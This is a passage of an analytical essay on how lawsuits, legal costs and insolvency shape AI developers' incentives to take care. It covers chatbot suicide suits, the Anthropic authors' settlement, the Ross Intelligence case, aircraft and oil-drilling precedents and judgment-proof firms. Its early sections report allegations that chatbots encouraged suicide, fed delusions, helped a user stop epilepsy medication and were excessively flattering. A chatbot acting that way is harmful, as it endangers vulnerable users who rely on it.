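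Later suits cover a wider range of harms. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan alleged that ChatGPT had helped their daughter stop taking her epilepsy drug before she died. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death (EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

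*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law alone had co-filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI with other firms before it added four more in mid-October 2026. Many of the complaints are now part of a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge handles the preliminary stages of similar suits from across California. Tech Justice Law (2026) says one of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

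Coordination should help the families. Their lawyers can share documents and experts, which makes each unit of legal effort cheaper, and a ruling on a common question affects every case, which gives OpenAI more to lose. In the contest model from the previous section, both changes raise the defendant's cost from an accident. The drawback is that coordination takes time. In October 2026, 14 months after the Raines sued, lawyers still expected to add cases to the proceeding.

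State governments are also suing. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate suit. These eight states share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints. The states accuse OpenAI mainly of claiming that its products were safe when they weren't, especially for children, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Many of the claims resemble those that states brought against Meta, which settled in August.

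A state is a harder opponent than a bereaved family because it has no medical bills, can sustain a case for a decade, and doesn't need a large payment to make a case worthwhile. OpenAI now has to answer similar claims in nine state courts at once. The eight states that sued in October can reuse each other's work, which gives them the economy of scale that Galanter saw as the company's advantage.

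The states also raise harms too small for an individual to sue over, as the contest model would predict. Their complaints mention poor tax advice, for example, whereas the private suits described above concern deaths, suicide attempts and serious mental illness. If only states pursue small losses, a developer's reason to prevent them depends on what attorneys general prioritise.

Suits about misleading safety claims may not encourage safety as much as suits about injuries do, because a developer can reduce its risk of being sued for deception by promising less as well as by making its product safer. The states rely partly on warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders, and on OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Using a company's own disclosures against it gives its lawyers a reason to advise researchers to write less down. Iowa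 has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

### What Anthropic paid authors

The largest known payment comes from a different kind of case, a copyright suit in which nobody was physically hurt. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in August 2024 for copying their books from pirate libraries. The case involved statutory damages, which are amounts set by Congress that claimants can recover without proving what they lost. The court also certified a class, which let the three authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

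In June 2025 the judge ruled that training an AI model on books was permitted as fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He certified the class in July. In September, about 13 months into the dispute, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 books, roughly $3,000 each, and to destroy the pirated files. The plaintiffs' lawyers came from Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, two large firms with long experience of such cases.

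The statute allows between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful copying, or between $360 million and $72 billion for 480,000 books. Even a 2% chance of the maximum would have had an expected cost of more than $1.4 billion, and few companies of any size could have survived paying the maximum. Anthropic had already complained to the courts that a class this large put it under enormous pressure to settle.

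The class action combined nearly half a million claims into one trial, so Anthropic could not spread its risk across many cases, as repeat players normally can. Like a crash victim, the company faced a single trial that would decide everything, and it paid to avoid that risk. The authors could wait because each had little money at stake.

The settlement didn't change the law, because no appeal court reviewed the fair use ruling. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that courts had not yet authoritatively settled how copyright law applies to training. Anthropic keeps a favourable trial ruling on training, while the authors have $1.5 billion but no precedent against it from a higher court.

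Unlike the authors, families suing over a suicide can rarely combine their claims, because courts seldom certify a class when the facts differ so much between cases. Each family must also prove that a chatbot caused the death and what the loss was worth. The million computer owners in the earlier worm example would have losses similar enough that a court might certify a class, turning a million claims of $1,000 into one of $1 billion, but they would still have to prove those losses because no statute sets minimum damages for them. Anthropic's payment is therefore little guide to what a developer would pay after an accident. It does show that even a rich developer will pay quickly when claimants can combine their claims and needn't prove their losses.

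### Signs that companies wear claimants down

Companies have used tactics that could exhaust a family. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial service, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. A company accused of causing a suicide can legitimately look for other causes, and the people at the service might know of some. But the request cost OpenAI almost nothing, and it made the lawsuit more painful for the parents. The contest model includes only financial costs, so it leaves out this kind of pressure.

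Developers may also use arbitration clauses, which send a dispute to a private arbitrator whose decision sets no precedent and usually covers only one customer. A Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her family's claim into arbitration under terms her son had accepted at 15, and that those terms capped the company's liability at $100. Character.AI denied asserting that cap in her case. Texas families were among those who settled a few months later, so the clause doesn't appear to have defeated their claims. It would probably work better against an adult user with a smaller claim.

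Delays have been modest so far. Garcia settled in under 15 months and the authors' case in about 13, so neither company dragged its case out for years, as we would expect if it were trying to wear the claimants down. But a quick settlement can also be a low one, especially if the claimants can't bear to relive a death in front of a jury. Only the settlement amounts could show whether that happened, and in the injury cases they are secret.

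These cases also make claimants' chances look better than they are, because the families who reached court are the ones who found a specialist lawyer. Specialists who work for a share of the award are more likely to take a case against a rich company over a child's death than one for an adult who lost some savings. Nobody has counted the people who gave up before filing. If large companies do escape liability by outlasting people, most of the evidence would be in the cases that were never filed.

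Comparing developers by size has a similar problem, because almost every plaintiff in this section sued a company that was very rich or, like Character.AI, had recently been worth $1 billion. Developers with five employees may have made many harmful chatbots, but a lawyer who is paid a share of the award has little reason to sue them.

### Why the companies changed their products

Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products after families sued them. The table lists the main changes alongside the lawsuits and other pressures at the time.

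| Date | Change | Lawsuit shortly before | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources | Garcia, within a day | Press coverage of the death |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering | None over suicide | Complaints from users |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Raine, a month earlier | A Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a Senate hearing |
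| October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for users under 18 | More families, a month earlier | The same inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill |
| December 2026 | Character.AI leaves accounts of under-18s out of its sale | None new | Objections from attorneys general |

The timing is the strongest evidence that the lawsuits prompted the companies' safety changes. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and introduced them within five weeks. The changes also match the allegations closely, since both concern children and self-harm. But Character.AI announced its pop-ups so soon after Garcia sued that it must have begun work on them earlier, though it may have known that a suit was coming.

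Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for teenagers is much harder to attribute to lawsuits. By then, Senate Democrats had questioned the company about safety, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered it to explain how it protected children, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. The day before the announcement, two senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. Any of these could have been enough to prompt the decision. Developers also sometimes fix a fault within days because users complain, without a family suing, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that made its chatbot too flattering.

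Some of that outside pressure began with the lawsuits, however. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that several of them had started investigating Character.AI after Garcia's suit. Her complaint also gave reporters a detailed account that the company's lawyers had to answer in public. A lawsuit can therefore make a company more careful even if the company expects to pay very little, regardless of how well its lawyers perform in court. This effect depends on publicity, which a confidential settlement cuts short, and is probably weaker for a company that few people have heard of.

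The lawsuits probably brought these changes forward and focused them on children, but the record doesn't show that expected damages, the L in the care model, caused them. Deterrence is supposed to work before anyone is hurt, and Character.AI faced the threat of tort liability from the day it launched. According to the states, it still lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025, while its records showed more than 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18. If that is right, the general threat of liability had little effect on the company before a mother sued it.

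The states have tried to make the changes permanent, with mixed results. They negotiated with Character.AI over safety terms but failed to reach agreement before it filed for bankruptcy. Kentucky had sued the company on January 8, 2026, just after news of the families' settlement broke, so paying the families didn't end its legal trouble. When 40 states and the District of Columbia objected to the rules for the bankruptcy sale, the judge indicated that he would overrule them (Rijo, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, 2026). The company later agreed to keep minors' accounts out of the sale, which is the change that a legal challenge explains best. In *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, Faisal (2026) links it to the objections of 42 attorneys general.

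The limit on teenagers' chats is less secure. Bot Mutiny reports that the states complain that the limit applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors, and that users can bypass it. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain the app's safety standards, but the states point out that the limit is voluntary and that a new owner could remove it at any time.

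## Legal costs that weigh most on small developers

A developer has to pay lawyers when someone sues it, even if it did nothing wrong. The lawyers answer the complaint and try to get the case dismissed. If that fails, the developer must search its files for documents the other side requests, a stage called discovery, and hire experts to explain its model to a jury. The cost depends more on the case than on the size of the defendant. A claim that a chatbot caused a suicide raises the same questions about causation and design for a small developer as for a large one.

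Legal costs rise with a company's size, but less than in proportion to its revenue. A large company has more emails to search and more managers to question, and both sides spend more when more money is at stake, as in the contest model. If defending one suit costs $3 million, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than three hours, while a startup with annual revenue of $6 million needs six months.

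In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Eugene Volokh considers how lawsuits over AI models' false statements about people could affect competition. Each claim would be expensive to defend even if the company won. The richest companies could afford good lawyers and an occasional defeat, but new competitors might stay out of the market. Volokh takes this concern seriously but notes that courts have allowed similar claims against many other industries, on the theory that the people a new product injures shouldn't have to pay for innovation.

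### Suits that follow accidents and suits that don't

Legal costs that arise only after an accident make a developer more careful, because preventing the accident also avoids the legal bill. In the care model from the first section, suppose an accident does $40 million of harm. If victims always sue and win half the time, the developer expects an accident to lead to $20 million in damages, and it spends $0.41 million on care. Adding a $10 million legal bill raises that spending to $0.73 million, which is closer to the $1.0 million it would spend if it had to pay for all the harm. The legal bill partly makes up for the damages the developer doesn't pay when victims lose.

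Developers face other suits no matter how careful they are. Safety testing doesn't prevent patent and copyright claims, for example, or a claim over an injury that the product didn't cause. The cost of these suits works like a charge for being in business, which, as the first section showed, doesn't change the level of care that costs a developer least overall.

That result assumes that a developer can always find the money for worthwhile safety work, and a startup often can't. Say the startup with $6 million in revenue has $4 million left after its other costs, and plans to spend $2 million of that on testing to win over business customers. A $3 million legal bill leaves it with $1 million. On the model's accident curve, cutting care from 2 to 1 raises the chance of an accident from 3.3% to 5%. The large developer would pay the same bill without cutting its testing budget.

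In many real suits, care lowers a developer's legal costs without removing them. A careful developer may still face a negligence claim, but good testing records could help it end the case sooner.

High defence costs also make weak claims worth bringing. A defendant that is certain to win at trial still saves money by settling for anything less than the $3 million the trial would cost. A large developer may refuse to settle, because a reputation for paying would attract more claims. A startup that can't afford the trial and doesn't expect to be sued again has more reason to settle.

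### Ross Intelligence

Ross Intelligence began as a student project at the University of Toronto in 2014 and built an AI search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court rulings. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it. Many of the questions in the memos came from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for the company's Westlaw database. Thomson Reuters sued for copyright infringement in May 2020. By December, Ross had announced it would shut down its service at the end of January 2021.

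In its *Announcement* (2020), ROSS Intelligence blamed its shutdown on the lawsuit, which it said had kept it from raising more money. LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down* (2020) adds that the suit also kept ROSS from exploring a sale. This is mostly ROSS's own account, and the company may have been running short of money anyway. The last funding round that LawNext mentions, for $8.7 million, was in 2017.

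Ross closed because it lost access to investors. Legal fees don't seem to have been the cause, since it had insurance to cover them. A profitable company can fund a long lawsuit from its own revenue and keep operating, but a startup that loses money depends on regular funding rounds, and an unresolved claim can deter investors. Character.AI's legal troubles may have hurt it in the same way. Anthropic, by contrast, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and filed to go public a year later.

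The insurance let Ross keep litigating after its business closed. National Magazine's *The battle to free legal information* reports that Ross filed an antitrust counterclaim in January 2021, days before its service ended. The trial court ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that fair use didn't excuse it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that ruling on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, treated the case as an ordinary copyright dispute in which a newcomer had used a competitor's material for a very similar purpose.

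In October Ross asked for an extension until November 3 to seek a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It has since urged the full court to reconsider the decision, as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports. The appeal covered only part of the dispute, so the case still has no final judgment more than six years after Thomson Reuters sued.

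The rulings so far suggest that Thomson Reuters had a good claim, but Ross announced its closure before any court had decided whether it had infringed anything. A month earlier, the judge then in charge of the case had asked whether Thomson Reuters was merely speculating that Ross had used its material. A startup with a perfect defence would have had the same trouble with investors, and might have closed too. Spending on safety would not have helped, because the suit was about where Ross got its training data.

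### How much heavier the burden is for small firms

Chien (2014), in *Startups and Patent Trolls*, studied companies that own patents mainly to demand payment from others. At least 55% of the distinct companies they sued had annual revenue below $10 million, compared with 16% of defendants in patent suits brought by ordinary companies. Chien also surveyed technology startups and found that smaller companies were more likely to report that a patent demand had seriously disrupted their business, for example by delaying hiring or forcing a product change. Startups with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of damage patent demands cause than of how common that damage is.

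The most widely quoted figures on small firms come from a study commissioned by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that campaigns to limit lawsuits. *Tort Costs for Small Businesses* (McKnight and Hinton, 2023) estimates that businesses with revenue under $10 million earned 20% of business revenue in 2021 but bore 48% of tort liability costs, or $160 billion. Relative to revenue, the smallest businesses paid more than seven times as much as the largest.

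However, $97 billion of the $160 billion is an estimate of what small businesses would have paid to insure risks they left uninsured. An uninsured shop that never faces a claim therefore adds to the total without paying anything. The table separates out the insured part, which the study ties to the premiums insurers report.

| Annual revenue | Estimated tort cost per $1,000 of revenue | Insured part only |
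|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | $35.56 | $9.30 |
| $1 million to $4.9 million | $9.45 | $6.40 |
| $5 million to $9.9 million | $7.80 | $5.91 |
| $10 million to $50 million | $7.07 | $5.25 |
| Over $50 million | $4.75 | $2.54 |

Large companies also leave some risks uninsured, but they often set money aside and pay the claims themselves, so more of their estimated uninsured cost is likely to be money they actually spend. If we count all of the uninsured cost for large companies and none for the smallest businesses, the gap falls from more than seven times to about two. The true figure is probably between those two.

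The Chamber's estimates also vary widely between editions. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that small businesses bore 81% of the costs in 2008, and Liability Risk and Insurance's *Disproportionate tort liability cost burden for US small businesses* gives 53% for 2018. Their share of revenue was nearly the same in 2008 as in 2021, so much of the drop from 81% to 48% may come from changes in method. The totals include compensation as well as legal fees, and cover everything from van crashes to medical errors. They support the claim that liability costs small firms more relative to their size, but are a poor guide to how much more it would cost a small AI developer.

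*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared the liability costs of US manufacturers with their spending on product research. Research spending rose with liability costs when those costs were low or moderate, and fell when they were very high. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. Some of that research presumably went into safer designs, although research spending isn't a measure of safety. If legal costs are partly fixed, a small firm is more likely than a large one to face costs high enough to reduce its research spending.

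### Why many small developers never face a suit

A small developer may avoid these costs altogether because it has too little money to be worth suing. If the startup with $4 million in the bank spends $3 million defending itself, a claimant who wins can recover at most $1 million. A lawyer who would receive a third of that, after paying for experts, will probably turn the case down, especially if a richer company also contributed to the accident. The prospect of high defence costs can therefore protect the startup from being sued, even though paying them could ruin it.

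If small developers are rarely sued, their average legal burden is lighter than the cost of one suit suggests. As an example with invented frequencies, a startup with $6 million in annual revenue that faces one $3 million suit every fifty years pays an average of $60,000 a year, or 1% of revenue. A large developer with $10 billion in annual revenue that faces twenty such suits every year pays $60 million, or 0.6% of revenue. The average burdens are similar, but the large developer can budget for its costs, whereas the startup pays nothing for decades and then loses half a year's revenue at once.

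Ross had little money, as do many of the firms that receive patent demands, but their opponents had reasons to pursue them that an injured person doesn't have. A competitor benefits if a startup leaves the market, even without collecting damages. A patent owner who sends hundreds of similar demands spends little on each and can profit from small settlements. An injured person, however, needs a defendant who can pay for the injury. Small AI developers may therefore face most of their legal costs in disputes over data, patents and contracts, where spending more on safety wouldn't help them.

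### What happened when aircraft makers stopped production

Liability costs can affect safety by driving companies out of a market, as they did in the American small-aircraft industry. Makers of private planes and business jets paid $24 million in liability claims in 1977 and more than $200 million in 1985, according to Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022). Cessna stopped selling single-engine piston planes in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991. *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, shows that yearly shipments fell from 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994.

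In 1994 Congress barred most product liability suits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) cites GAO figures that a typical manufacturer faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s but only 80 in 2001. Cessna resumed production, and shipments reached 2,816 in 2000.

Liability explains only part of the decline. Works in Progress points out that airplane sales fell sharply from 1980, several years before insurance prices jumped. Fuel had become more expensive, a recession had begun, tax breaks for new planes later ended, and buyers could choose from a glut of used ones. Shipments of recreational vehicles also fell, by 75% between 1978 and 1980. Limiting liability did not bring the old market back. The manufacturers' association, GAMA, counted 3,230 airplane shipments in 2025, still far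 below the 1978 level.

The established makers' liability costs also barely changed when their sales collapsed, because victims could sue over any plane a company had ever built. Works in Progress gives the example of a maker with 50,000 planes in use. If its sales drop from 5,000 a year to 500, its insurance bill stays about the same, but the insurance cost per new plane rises tenfold.

This kind of fixed cost favours newcomers, because they have no old planes to be sued over. Aviation Consumer's *The World According to GARA* notes that Cirrus wasn't yet a production manufacturer in the early 1990s. In 2025 it delivered 797 aircraft, while Textron, which owns Cessna, delivered 639 (Shay, *One Aircraft Category Dominates General Aviation Aircraft Deliveries*). The 1994 law gave Cirrus no direct protection until its first planes turned 18. A new AI developer likewise has no old products to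 be sued over, while a large developer may have to defend models it released years ago.

Flying may have become more dangerous when manufacturers cut production. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that liability costs reduced sales of new planes by 90%, so pilots kept flying old ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some pilots to build their own planes, which crash more often. But if fuel prices and taxes caused much of the fall in sales, liability caused only some of the extra accidents.

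Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 to see what happened when a plane turned 18 and its owner lost the right to sue the manufacturer. The manufacturer had chosen the design long before, so any sudden change in accidents at that age would have to come from owners and pilots. Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) reports that, in the published version of the study, the end of liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. Owners flew these planes less, especially at night, and filed flight plans more often.

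The pilots' behaviour is an example of moral hazard, in which people take less care when someone else bears the loss. Moral hazard matters for AI accidents that users can prevent, such as losing files because a company let an agent delete them without a backup. It matters much less when the victims are strangers, who can do little to protect themselves. The study also can't show whether manufacturers would design new planes as carefully without liability, because the law still held them liable for a plane's first 18 years.

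Liability may even have discouraged some safety improvements. In *Waypoints looking back*, the pilots' association AOPA recalls that established manufacturers feared adding a safety feature to new planes would invite suits over old planes that lacked it. An AI developer could have the same worry about a new safeguard, though it can often update or withdraw an old model, while an aircraft maker can't easily rebuild planes it sold decades ago.

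### Whether exit makes an industry safer

When a developer closes, the effect on safety depends on where its customers go. Ross sent its customers to three competitors, so lawyers kept using online legal research, but from fewer suppliers. Character.AI went bankrupt, but its app is for sale as a going business. Pilots who couldn't afford new planes flew old ones. People who lose access to a small developer's chatbot might similarly move to a free model that nobody maintains, which could make accidents more likely.

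Damages push careless developers out of business more than careful ones, because careless developers have more accidents. Legal costs that arise regardless of care don't have this effect. A careful startup has as much trouble paying a $3 million legal bill as a careless one with the same revenue, and it has already spent some of its money on testing. If fixed legal costs force small developers out, we should expect a more concentrated industry without any particular gain in safety.

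Concentration could still reduce accidents if large developers are more careful, for instance because they can spread the cost of a testing team over more customers. But it would also move business to the companies best at defending lawsuits. In the contest model, an accident costs a large developer with cheap legal effort less than half as much as it costs an inexperienced startup, provided the startup can pay. If customers move from the startup to the large developer, the company responsible for preventing accidents loses less money when one happens.

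## When a developer cannot pay for the harm it causes

A startup with $250 million in assets can lose no more than that in an accident, whether the accident does $300 million of harm or $3 billion. The victims bear the rest. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a company treats any harm larger than its assets as if it were equal to them. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident that does $100,000 of harm than one that does $30,000.

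In the care model from the first section, suppose that victims always sue and always win. A developer with assets A then minimises

x + p(x) × min(H, A).

With the same accident curve as before, and all amounts in millions of dollars, a developer whose assets A are less than the harm H it could do spends √(0.1A) − 1 on care. A developer with assets of 250 that could do 1,000 of harm therefore spends 4 when the right amount is 9, and its chance of an accident is 2% instead of 1%. On this curve, as long as a judgment-proof developer spends anything on care, its accidents are √(H/A) times as likely as they should be. They are twice as likely if its assets are a quarter of the harm, and ten times as likely if its assets are a hundredth.

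A judgment-proof developer also launches products that it shouldn't. The developer with 250 in assets expects a total cost of 9, made up of 4 for care and a 2% chance of losing 250. It would therefore launch a product worth 10 to it, even though victims would bear another 15 in expected harm, bringing the cost to society to 24. A developer that could pay in full would face an expected cost of 19 and drop the product. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

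The problem is smaller under negligence. In the first section's example, a developer meets the standard of care as long as an accident would cost it at least 250, and on this curve the threshold is always a quarter of the harm. A moderately underfunded developer may therefore still take proper care if courts set the standard correctly, but a very poor one won't.

### Which precautions a judgment-proof developer skips

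Shavell assumed that taking care doesn't use up assets. This is true of a driver who pays attention to the road, but a developer has to pay for testing. Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) showed that a company that pays for care out of limited assets may take too much care as well as too little. Miceli and Segerson's *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (2002) explains why. If an accident would bankrupt the developer, each dollar it spends on testing is a dollar that victims can't collect afterwards. If the probability of an accident is p, the developer would have lost that dollar anyway with probability p, so a dollar of care costs it only 1 − p dollars.

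When accidents are unlikely, this discount hardly matters. At an accident probability of 2%, care becomes 2% cheaper, and the developer with $250 million spends $4.01 million on it instead of $4 million. Only developers with $999 million to $1,009 million would overspend on care, by at most $50,000. The discount could matter for frequent accidents, but most developers can pay for those.

Miceli and Segerson then add legal costs, which make the problem worse for the smallest companies. Suppose a trial costs each side 20, and the developer pays its own lawyers before victims receive anything. Nobody gains by suing a developer with assets of 40 or less, so it spends nothing on care and has a 10% chance of an accident. If trials were free, it would spend about 1 and the chance would be about 5%. A developer with 43 would spend 3 on care to bring its assets down to 40 and avoid a lawsuit. But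 paying a dividend of 3 would protect it equally well, and its owners would presumably prefer that.

How much insolvency weakens a company's incentive to take a precaution depends on the type of precaution. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, distinguish precautions that make an accident less likely, such as a ship's radar, from those that make it less severe, such as lifeboats. A company gains nothing from making an accident less severe if the accident would bankrupt it anyway. In their example, a company with assets of 100 has a 10% chance of causing harm of 120. If it drops a precaution and the harm rises to 240, the expected harm doubles to 24, but the company still expects to pay 10. If it instead lets the probability rise to 20%, it expects to pay 20, so it still has some reason to prevent accidents.

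Testing before release makes an accident less likely, while other precautions limit the harm if one happens, such as a way to disable an escaped model or a limit on how many machines an agent can reach. Suppose a system for stopping a computer worm costs 5 and would cut the harm from 1,000 to 400, and the chance of an accident is 2%. The system is well worth buying, since it reduces expected harm by 12. A developer with assets of 600 could pay for all of the smaller harm, yet it does better without the system. Without it, the developer has a 2% chance of losing 600, an expected loss of 12. With it, the developer would pay 5 for the system and 8 in expected damages, a total of 13.

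By Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's formula, the developer would buy the system only if it had at least 650. A company that could pay for a well-contained accident may therefore choose not to buy it, even though the company could not pay for an uncontained accident. It may also spend more on prevention than is worthwhile, because it wants to avoid losing everything. So small developers may test their models reasonably well but prepare very little for problems the tests miss.

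### What owners lose besides the cash

In Shavell's model, a bankrupt company loses only its current assets. But the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric point out that its owners also lose the profits they expected to make later. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) applies their argument to AI. Suppose the owners of the startup with $250 million expect future profits worth another $500 million today. They would treat an accident as a loss of $750 million and spend 7.7 on care instead of 4.

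The victims might still collect only $250 million. Much of an AI startup's value lies in its software, its reputation and its staff, who can leave when it fails. The owners can therefore lose far more than a court can recover for victims. This makes startups more careful than their cash alone would, but it doesn't compensate anyone they injure.

But the wish to survive can also reduce care. If a company is more likely to fail from running out of money than from a lawsuit, spending on safety raises its risk of failure. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, such a company takes even less care than Shavell predicts. Trout thinks many AI startups are in this position, since they lose money quickly and their investors expect rapid growth. Character.AI fits this description. Trout also cites studies of other industries in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more injured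 workers, although a simple shortage of cash could also explain those results.

A startup's assets can also shrink while a case is pending, so deterrence depends on how much money the developer expects to have when the court rules. Suppose the startup with $250 million spends $80 million a year more than it earns, and a claim takes three years to reach judgment. Unless it raises more money, it will have $10 million left, and a developer that expects to lose only $10 million in an accident spends nothing on care.

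### What happened when Texas made drillers insure

Small oil companies are a good test of Shavell's predictions, because the damage from a well can exceed the value of the company that drilled it. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to examine how companies of different sizes responded. Its online appendix covers companies that produced oil or gas between 1997 and 2006. The rule took effect in March 2002. Companies couldn't easily choose when it first applied to them, because the regulator had assigned the months in which they renewed their licences.

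The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably after the law, while large drillers' violations showed no meaningful change. Better equipment or stricter inspections would probably have affected both groups. More likely, the law changed little for large drillers because they could already pay for the damage they did.

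Part of the improvement came from companies that stopped drilling. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Small drillers had apparently been taking too little care and drilling too much, as Shavell predicted. The new rule fell hardest on careless drillers because insurers considered a company's safety record when setting its premium, whereas fixed legal bills can close a careful startup as easily as a careless one.

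The rule didn't solve the problem. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that nearly 8,900 inactive wells in Texas had no established owner in May 2025, because the companies responsible were bankrupt or no longer existed. At least eight of these orphan wells had burst with brine since October 2024, costing the state millions of dollars.

Larger companies can also get rid of old wells by selling them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-revenue wells are transferred especially often, and tend to go to companies with lower revenue. The transferred wells keep producing similar amounts, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. A large AI developer could similarly sell an ageing model to a company with few assets, though victims might still sue the developer over how it built the model.

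### Large companies with thinly funded subsidiaries

A company can keep a dangerous business and still limit its losses by putting the business in a subsidiary with few assets of its own. The law treats the two as separate companies, so if the subsidiary goes bankrupt, its victims usually can't collect from the parent. This can make a company worth billions judgment-proof for one part of what it does.

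Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins argued in 1990 that the risk of very large claims also leads companies to hand dangerous stages of production to separate firms. Trout counts their study and Boomhower's as strong evidence that companies respond to the limit on what they can lose.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used a Supreme Court ruling to measure how protecting parent companies from liability affects pollution. *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) narrowed the circumstances in which a parent must pay to clean up a site that its insolvent subsidiary polluted. Some federal appeals courts had previously held parents liable merely for having the ability to control the subsidiary. After the ruling, a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting facility. Other appeals courts already used a similarly narrow test, so the ruling changed much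 less in their regions.

Akey and Appel compared plants in the two kinds of region, using data on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released about 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants polluted more because they took less care rather than because they produced more. Investors seem to have recognized that the protection was valuable, since shares in the parents most exposed to the ruling gained about 1% more than expected around the time of the oral arguments.

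The effect was strongest among less solvent subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof model predicts, and was driven by parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. The 5% to 9% increase reflects only the strengthening of a protection that these parents already partly had, so it doesn't show how much cleaner the plants would have been if parents had always paid.

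A study of chemical companies found a much larger difference. Each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. But companies may add layers because a business already pollutes heavily, so this figure is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the *Bestfoods* comparison.

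*Liability and organizational choice* argues that a nearly insolvent contractor takes less care, which can create more liability than outsourcing avoids. A parent that still has to pay for some of a thinly funded subsidiary's accidents might therefore be better off keeping the work in-house.

A large AI developer would also find it hard to move its main business into a subsidiary. The same engineers, computers and brand usually support all its products, and under a test like the one in *Bestfoods*, a parent that ran the model itself would remain liable. A subsidiary would limit the parent's liability more effectively for a self-contained product, such as a companion app or a fleet of robots. The subsidiary would then have the safety incentives of a small developer, even though its parent had a large developer's legal department.

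### Which AI developers could pay $20 billion

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked which developers could pay damages of $20 billion. That figure is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, not an estimate of the harm AI might do. The table summarises Trout's answers from mid-2025.

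| Developer | Finances in mid-2025 | Able to pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Almost certainly |
| xAI | Valuation of $80 billion, a large supercomputer and Elon Musk's backing | More likely than other startups |
| OpenAI | Valuation of $300 billion, but an estimated loss of $5 billion in 2024 | Unclear |
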